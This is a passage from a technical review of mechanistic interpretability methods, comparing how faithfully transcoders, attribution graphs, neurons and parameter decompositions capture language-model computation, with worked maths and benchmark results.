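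Features from cross-layer transcoders have given less complete circuits on another task. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should finish with "Mary". The best circuits of 200 features per prompt had an average faithfulness of 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.55 in Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The models, the task and the zero point all differ from those in the agreement test, so these scores are not evidence that neurons are better.

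Chen and colleagues also tried to correct for units that matter only in combination. If $R$ is how much of the behaviour a set of features restores, they measure

$$R(\{a,b\})-R(\{a\})-R(\{b\}),$$

which is large when two features do more together than separately. Using this to choose among borderline features raised faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma for circuits of 50 features. At 200 features it made no difference. Ranking features one at a time seems to lose a little at small sizes, but the loss is far too small to explain why these circuits are incomplete.

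### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers switch units off. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier projects and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also retested a well-known circuit of attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for the same name-completion task. In the original test, the circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's. Under other reasonable procedures, this percentage could rise above 100% or fall below 0%.

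| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only at specific ones | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
| Average each sentence's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

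The last row depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, while averaging the two sentences' scores of 50% and 200% gives 125%. In the actual results, the middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences.

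Some of the sensitivity arises because the ablation partly defines the task. If every sentence in the dataset calls for a name, replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. Setting activations to zero erases that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name. Miller and colleagues confirmed this in tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes, but all recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the search.

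A faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows how it was measured, but neurons and features can still be compared fairly if both are measured the same way. Arora and colleagues also ranked nodes without the counterpart sentences and tested the circuits with both mean and zero ablation. Hidden activations gave the smallest circuits either way.

Researchers have since responded by standardizing the test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, the models and the sentence that supplies the replacement activations for each input. It also scores circuits at many sizes. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's connections, one of its two measures is

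$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk,$$

where 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.7. A method whose circuits did nothing at any size up to half the model would score 0.75 and not 1, because the whole model's automatic faithfulness of 1 pulls up the end of the curve. The measure also gives little weight to small circuits. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, everything that happens below 1% of the connections can change the score by at most 0.01, although circuits that small are the ones a person might understand.

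The benchmark's other measure is the area under the faithfulness curve itself, where higher is better. It can exceed 1, and in one case reached 3.2, when the circuits' outputs favour the right answer more strongly than the model's do. A score above 1 may help someone looking for the parts that support a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the circuits accurately reproduce what the model does.

Results still depended on the ablation method after standardization. For GPT-2 on the name task, one ranking method had a CMD of 0.29 when it used averages and 0.03 when it used the same kind of replacement as the final test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which teams improved the scores by combining several rankings and by dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample. The gains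 in CMD were small where the baselines were already near zero, and the second approach did worse than a simple baseline on one Llama task, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. These circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the results are not direct evidence about how neurons compare with features.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

A circuit in the sense above covers a task. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one from the local replacement model, with nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. With attention patterns and normalization factors frozen, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

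$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed weight for that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation that reaches one stops there.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. To compute them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1, and multiply along paths. The replacement score, introduced earlier, is the share of influence on the output that goes all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. (It has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit, and here higher is better.)

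The completeness and replacement scores diverge as a chain of features gets longer. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, the completeness score stays at 0.8, while the replacement score after $n$ steps is $0.8^n$, or 0.51 after three.

Ameisen and colleagues give these values for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

| Replacement model | Completeness score | Replacement score |
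|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so errors supply about the same share of the input at each step. Path length could account for most of the gap in the other column. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones, and $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ while $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter. It doesn't show whether the original model also takes the shorter route.

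Graphs also need pruning to be readable, and the deleted nodes then count as errors. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

### Making the same change in both models

The local replacement model matches the original on its prompt because of the error terms, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects:

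1. Run both models on the prompt and record their activations.
2. Make the same change at one token in each, for example by altering an early feature, with attention patterns frozen in both.
3. At each later layer, subtract the original activations from the changed ones.
4. Compare the two differences, using their cosine similarity and the normalized squared error.

The error terms are constants, so they cancel in the subtraction. What remains depends on how each model responds.

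One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies a squared error of at least $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so most of the disagreement was in direction, not size. The disagreement then grew from layer to layer, gradually in direction but badly in size. The researchers suspect the frozen normalization factors, which stop the replacement model from rescaling a disturbed stream as the original does.

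Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test. Per-layer transcoders had a much lower replacement score than cross-layer ones but roughly the same cosine similarities. These results matter for the choice of proxy because a graph with fewer errors is evidently not always a better guide to how the original model responds.

A second experiment checked individual links. The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model, and compared the changes with the influence the graphs had predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.72. They used absolute values, so the experiment tested the strength of the effects but not their sign.

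Some of that agreement is hard to avoid. Changing a feature adds a known vector to the stream, and a later feature reads the stream through known weights, so with attention frozen the direct effect of one on the other is nearly certain to appear. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if a graph has feature A exciting B, which excites C, then inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, and the real test is whether C and the output also change as the graph predicts. A correlation computed only on such indirect effects would be more informative than one that also includes direct effects.

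### What a successful intervention supports

In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues change groups of related features and watch the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the activations of the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98. The size path still worked, and the new last digit was that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had used the 6 twice. The experiment supports the existence of two separate paths better than it supports any exact account of the digit path.

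Arora and colleagues did something similar with neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

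These groups match those that earlier work found with cross-layer transcoder features in a different model. The match is good evidence that language models pass through an intermediate step like "Texas". It is not a reason to prefer either features or neurons, because both passed the same test.

An intervention on the original model can show that certain activations affect the output, which a correlation cannot. It is much weaker evidence that the model itself uses the changed unit. Changing any direction that overlaps with the right one will have some effect, and SAEs whose decoders stayed close to random directions scored about as well on editing as fully trained ones. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, since another unit may take over, as B does for A in the table of circuit scores.

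Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activations to change the output, and they typically chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Both choices make an intervention more likely to succeed, and a large change can put the model in states that never occur on ordinary text. A useful control would be to change random groups of features equally strongly, with the same freedom to choose layers.

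### Swapping in a known variable

A stricter intervention copies activations from one run of the model into another, which avoids unnatural activations and lets researchers predict a specific new answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses it to test whether a method can locate a variable in a model's reasoning. Suppose the variable is the 1 carried in $17+25$. The researcher runs the model on $30+47$, where nothing is carried, and copies the activations of the units thought to hold the carry into the run on $17+25$. If those units hold only the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

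Mueller and colleagues applied this test mostly to the residual stream. They trained a mask to select which units to swap, choosing either from the stream's own coordinates or from the features of public SAEs. For comparison, they swapped the whole vector, and they also used distributed alignment search, which learns new directions for the variable from examples of the right answers. These are some of the scores, averaged over layers:

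| Variable | Model | Learned directions | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, science quiz | Gemma-2-2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right choice, science quiz | Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Language of a city | Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried 1 in addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

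Coordinates beat SAE features in all 16 combinations of model and variable that included SAEs. But at the best single layer for each method, SAE features scored higher in three of the 16, by one point each. Best-layer scores can be misleading, though. Swapping the whole vector scored 100% at some layer for several variables that hold the answer itself, because copying everything late in the model copies the other run's answer.

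Mueller and colleagues summarize this result as SAE features being no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector. The coordinates of the residual stream are not MLP neurons, and no nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so the result does not extend the finding on subject-verb agreement. The comparison also does not control for sparsity, because the score ignores how many units the mask selects. A mask that selects many arbitrary coordinates can capture a good part of almost any direction. SAE features are at a further disadvantage if part of the variable lies in the reconstruction error, because no choice of features can capture that part.

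The result still counts against a common use of SAEs, which is to isolate a variable that researchers already know they want and have examples of. These SAEs made such variables harder to isolate than the raw activations did, and directions learned specifically to isolate them usually worked best. SAEs might be useful for suggesting variables that nobody has thought to look for, but this benchmark does not test that.

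## Testing whether the proxy computes in the same way

Two computations can agree on every input in a test and still work differently. The functions $x$ and $x^3$ agree at −1, 0 and 1, so a test on those three numbers cannot tell them apart. One more input would, but no input can separate

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\qquad\text{from}\qquad |x|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x .$$

Both compute the same function, but the first uses two neurons and the second uses one neuron and a direct path from the input.

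A proxy can therefore lack mechanistic faithfulness in two ways. Its outputs may match the original component's on the test text but differ on other inputs, or they may match on every input but be computed through different steps. Splicing the proxy into the model and running it on the test text detects neither problem. Researchers usually call a cross-layer transcoder faithful if its outputs match the original's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that, by this standard, any two mechanisms with the same test outputs are equally faithful.

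### A feature that memorises one input

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong even when it imitates a single layer. The layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer with a penalty that roughly counts active features. The transcoder recovered the layer's solution almost exactly, with one feature for each neuron.

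He then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and writes $p$. One version of such a feature is

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2).$$

On $p$, $p\cdot x=3$, so the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. On other inputs, the feature activates only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which happens only about 2% of the time even when all three are nonzero. The ordinary features for these coordinates also changed direction, so they no longer activated on $p$.

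The sparsity penalty explains why training favours the memorising solution, which uses one active feature on $p$ where the faithful solution uses three. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data and each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, memorising lowers the average penalty by about $2r\lambda$ per input. It also causes some error on the rare inputs that resemble $p$. When Olah varied both the amount of repetition and the sparsity pressure, their product determined whether memorising features appeared, as this calculation predicts.

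A feature of this kind is sometimes correct, because language models do memorise some passages. Here it is wrong, because the layer treats $p$ like any other input. The mistake can't be detected from a reconstruction score, since both solutions give the right output on $p$.

### Comparing responses to small changes

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the change in one output divided by a tiny change in one input. The functions $x$ and $x^3$ each have one input and one output, so their Jacobians have a single entry. Both functions equal 1 when the input is 1, but raising the input to 1.01 raises $x$ by 0.01 and $x^3$ by about 0.03, so their Jacobians at 1 are 1 and 3.

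For the first three coordinates of the toy model at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorising}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first input raises only the first output in the layer, but in the transcoder it strengthens the memorising feature, which raises all three outputs.

Jacobian matching adds a term to the transcoder's training loss that penalises the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 in this example. Computing every entry would be far too slow for a real layer. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, the table has about 6.6 million entries for each token. But the sum can be estimated without filling in the table. Let $D$ be the difference between the two Jacobians and $v$ a vector whose coordinates are randomly 1 or −1. Then

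$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Dv\rVert^2=\text{the sum of the squared entries of } D .$$

In the example, $Dv=(v_2+v_3,\;v_1+v_3,\;v_1+v_2)$. Its squared length is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is 6. Each estimate takes little compute because it requires only the two components' responses to a nudge in one random direction.

When Olah trained the transcoder with this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated coordinates remained slightly rotated.

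A transcoder can also get around an L1 penalty by using features with small activations but steep slopes. For example, at $x=1$ the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x-99.9)$ has an activation of only 0.1 but a slope of 100. Such features can change the Jacobian a great deal while adding little to the output or the penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active features makes this harder, and Olah suggests also penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

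A perfect match might not be desirable. A layer might spread one property over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When the property is present, all ten neurons are active, and the layer becomes slightly sensitive to those other things. Olah regards this extra sensitivity as a side effect of superposition that a transcoder doesn't need to copy. The ideal score is therefore below a perfect match, but nobody knows by how much.

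Jacobian matching also cannot distinguish between two ways of computing the same function. The two formulas for $|x|$ have the same slope everywhere except at zero, where neither has one. If two functions have the same Jacobian everywhere, they can differ only by a constant. Comparing Jacobians is a stricter test of what a component does near the test data, but it does not show the steps directly. Olah considers it well suited to a single layer. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of terms, one for each active neuron, that combine the neuron's input and output weights, so it reflects the weights the layer is using on that input.

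### How real transcoders score

Researchers who evaluate a transcoder in this way usually report the cosine between the two tables, known as Jacobian similarity or Jacobian alignment.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured Jacobian alignment on an 18-layer model for a new kind of proxy. Its units, called transforms, multiply the layer's input by a matrix, so the direction a transform writes in can vary with the input, unlike that of a transcoder feature. At the same $L_0$, the new proxies had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders with the same number of parameters.

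Part of that advantage follows from the design. The Jacobian of a transcoder with $k$ active features has only $k$ simple terms, each the product of one decoder direction and one encoder direction. A single transform can supply dozens or hundreds of such terms. This limit on the number of terms depends on $L_0$, not dictionary size, so it does not explain another of their results, that transcoders seemed to align less well as they grew. Larger dictionaries also did slightly worse when Ameisen's team applied the same perturbations to both models. One possible reason is that a larger dictionary has more room for features that handle special cases. For addition, Lindsey and colleagues describe transcoder features that work like entries in a table, such as one for sums like 6 + 9 that end in 5. They call this description accurate in a sense, but think it misses structure that the model uses to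 represent numbers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested which features the alignment comes from. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a public transcoder's alignment was about 0.3. It was still about 0.3 when they used only the features that copy individual neurons, and about 0.05 when they used only the remaining features. Across six transcoders for three sizes of Gemma 3, the neuron copies had almost the same alignment as the full transcoder, and the remaining features had an alignment of around 0.1 in nearly all layers.

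The neuron copies are almost guaranteed to score high, because a feature that copies a neuron's input and output directions contributes nearly the same term to the Jacobian as the neuron does. The low score of the other features is more informative. A feature that combined several neurons the way the layer does should also match part of the layer's Jacobian, and most of these features apparently do not. Their score is still well above chance, since two random tables of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.0004.

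Olah's argument about superposition is a reason not to dismiss these features. A copy of a neuron gets credit for reproducing everything the neuron does, including side effects that a good description might leave out. A feature that isolated one property spread over ten neurons would match only part of what each of them contributes. The highest possible score is also below 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best alignment possible with the same number of active features, and found that keeping only the layer's most active neurons achieves most of that alignment. In late layers, the neurons kept scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, though they had the advantage of being part of the original model.

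Shabalin and Piotrowski also caution that this is a first-order test, which covers only very small changes and not the larger ones that researchers make in experiments. For example, a feature just below its threshold contributes nothing to the Jacobian, but a moderate change in the input could switch it on and greatly alter the output.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder can depart from the original computation in more ways than a per-layer one, because its early features can write directly to later layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network by hand to test whether training would lead to such departures.

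The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then $e=1$. If they are the other way round, $f=1$, and if they are equal, both are zero. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

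$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and no doubt about the mechanism.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, then wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled cases in which an XOR is false. A circuit drawn from these features would show the inputs producing the answer directly, with $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as unused by-products.

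In the real network, the second layer needs those intermediate values. If they are removed before that layer reads the stream, the network can no longer compute the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network captured this dependence, and its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

The difference comes from the loss function. When the answer is true, three of the network's neurons are active, one for each XOR and one for the answer. A faithful transcoder with one feature per neuron would be penalised for three active features, and the shortcut for only one. If the penalty only counts active features, the shortcut's extra decoder, which writes to the second layer, adds nothing to it. Some penalties also depend on the length of a feature's decoder, but they usually treat its decoders for different layers as one long vector. For three values of size 1, that vector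 has length $\sqrt3\approx1.7$, compared with a total of 3 for three separate features. The shortcut has the lower penalty either way, for much the same reason that memorising $p$ did in Olah's example.

Shortcuts require large tables when there are many cases to cover. With $n$ XORs instead of two, a network of the same design needs $2n+1$ neurons, but a table of the inputs for which the answer is true needs $2^n$ entries. Two XORs need 5 neurons or 4 entries, while ten need 21 neurons or 1,024 entries. The toy model therefore favors a table to an unusual degree. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that tables may be infeasible in larger problems, which would force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps.

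### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

No real language model has a known circuit to check against, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs that features had moved to early layers. In GPT-2 small, they trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders under otherwise matched conditions. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

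They then used public transcoders for Gemma 2 2B to trace the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the features' contributions were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but they also fit a harmless explanation. Cross-layer transcoders are designed partly to use a single feature for a property that several layers build up together. A faithful transcoder would assign that feature to the earliest of those layers, which would also shift activity towards the earlier layers. Interrupting the original model between layers would help tell the two explanations apart. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely reinforce the same property, but fail if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed.

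The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell", the per-layer transcoders show two groups of active features in late layers. One promotes any form of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Suppressing the second group made the model predict "selling" instead. That group was also active on a licence the researchers invented, and suppressing it had a similar effect. On this account, the model combines general grammar with a small amount of memorised text.

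The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. Its circuit ran almost entirely from features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model recites the licence from memory. The experiment on the invented licence favours the first account over this one, because the verb features affected a text that the model could not have memorised. The experiment is not conclusive, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be right in this case. Olah's example also suggests that a transcoder would memorise more of a much-repeated text, such as this licence, than the model does.

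Shabalin and Piotrowski give further indirect evidence from cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The larger the share of a feature's decoder that went to later layers, the less the feature resembled any single neuron, with a correlation between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They suggest that the connections to later layers are unfaithful, but this test is weak because a property that several layers actually compute together would not resemble a single neuron either.

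Lange and colleagues propose applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, or limiting how many layers it can write to, but they have not tested either change. One reader who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers, so the way the penalty measures decoder length may not be the main cause.

### If only predictions matter

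Another reader questioned whether the toy result matters by itself. They argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and that the network should have been tested on inputs other than 1 and −1.

It is easy to construct such a test for a simple shortcut. Four units of the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big),$$

one for each choice of signs, add up to the correct answer on all 16 training inputs. Now let $a=1$, $b=1$, $c=1.5$ and $d=-1$. In the original network, $g=1.5$ and the other three intermediate values are zero, so the answer is $i=0.5$. In the shortcut, the largest number inside any of the brackets is $2.5-3=-0.5$, so the answer is 0. The difference in mechanism becomes a difference in output as soon as the input leaves the training set.

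Lange and colleagues agreed that testing on new inputs would be useful but not sufficient. A model could multiply two numbers by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. Both methods, if carried out perfectly, give the right answer to every question, so an explanation could predict every answer and still describe the wrong method.

The reader has a good point about evidence, because a wrong prediction is much easier to detect than a wrong step. But besides changing inputs, researchers ablate neurons, edit weights and train models further. Two mechanisms with identical outputs can respond differently to these interventions on the model, so the choice between them can matter in practice even if no input ever reveals it. If the network used the shortcut, disabling the second layer's neuron would leave the answer intact, but in the real network it removes the answer completely.

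### Decomposing the weights themselves

Ablating a transcoder feature does not usually correspond to any change in the original model's weights. One group of researchers has therefore switched from training proxies for activations to splitting the weights into parts. This approach, called parameter decomposition, began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). That method needed a lot of compute and was hard to tune, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, whose spliced losses appeared earlier, was the first to decompose a whole language model.

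The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts and a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta .$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The parts can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so they can describe properties in superposition. The model keeps its own neurons and nonlinearities, and any selection of parts gives a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

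Requiring the parts to add up to $W$ does very little to guarantee faithfulness. The undivided matrix meets the condition, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, and so do any matrix $A$ and its remainder $W-A$. Because $\Delta$ is defined as whatever is left over, the sum is exact even if the parts are random. Error terms produce a similarly trivial match in a local replacement model. The case for the parts has to rest on their simplicity and on what happens when researchers switch some of them off.

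For each token, a separate network estimates how necessary each part is, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The ablation test multiplies each part by some number between $g_c$ and 1, so a part with $g_c = 1$ stays fully on and a part with $g_c = 0$ can be on, off or anywhere in between. The test always treats the remainder as unnecessary. If the estimates are right, the model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of multipliers.

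Switching off all the unnecessary parts together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they would count as unnecessary under the weaker test, even though removing either alone changes the prediction.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition with a separate part for every text in the training data. Each part makes the model produce the right output on its own text and is declared necessary only there. One more part is added to make the sum correct. This decomposition meets the sum condition and passes the weaker test perfectly, although it is only a lookup table. It fails the full test because leaving the parts for other texts switched on would disrupt the output. The full test therefore rules out the kind of memorising that reconstruction scores could not detect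 in Olah's example.

Nobody can check every combination, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the most harmful. The search starts from one combination and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer model into about 10,000 parts that the model actually used, with an average of 205 necessary on each token. The result depended heavily on how long the search ran:

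| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. When run for 160 steps or more, the search finds combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts that make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they don't require complete robustness. Many unused parts can each contribute a little interference, and a determined search can make those contributions add up enough to change the output. Requiring that this never happen could rule out descriptions that are correct for all practical purposes. They suggest testing whether the parts withstand the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. That is reasonable, but the most important test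 still has no threshold for passing, and nobody knows how high a good transcoder's Jacobian alignment should be either.

There are two other limits on what the parts can explain. The method distinguishes parts by when they are necessary, so it would struggle to separate circuits that are all active on every token. This problem came up in discussion of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues. Knowing the parts is also not enough to know the computation, because the same neurons receive outputs from many parts and combine them nonlinearly. The team's graphs show how strongly one part influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone.

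### Larger models

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced the method, they described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for use on larger models. Later results are mixed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of texts. This may suit a researcher studying one behaviour, but it gives up the aim of accounting for the whole model.

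In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the earlier method to single matrices from three pretrained models and compared it with their own. In their method, a sparse feature of the residual stream switches each part on or off, and the active parts must together reproduce the matrix's output. They also tested a transcoder, which their equations include as a special case. To score interpretability, they asked a language model to pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a part, which guessing would do 20% of the time.

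| Matrix | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Transcoder | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 37% | 54% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 20% | 29% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 22% | 60% | 57% |

In the two larger models, the earlier method's parts could be recognised no better than chance. Removing the parts most closely tied to one chosen feature affected that feature no more selectively than removing random parts did. With the new method, the same experiment was about three to seven times as selective as random removal. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and covers one matrix per model, but the scores in the larger models are low enough to cast doubt on the claim that the earlier method is ready for models of that size.

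The new method achieves its scores by dropping the two requirements that distinguish parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues do not train the parts to add up to the original weights or to withstand ablation in arbitrary combinations, because those objectives had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. Dropping the ablation requirement matters much more than dropping the sum condition, which even an undivided matrix satisfies. Without the ablation requirement, the parts are again a sparse imitation of the matrix's output on ordinary text, and they could include the same kinds of memorised answers and shortcuts as a transcoder. Their interpretability and editing scores show that the parts are useful for finding and changing what a matrix writes, but neither score measures whether the model's own computation divides into the same parts.
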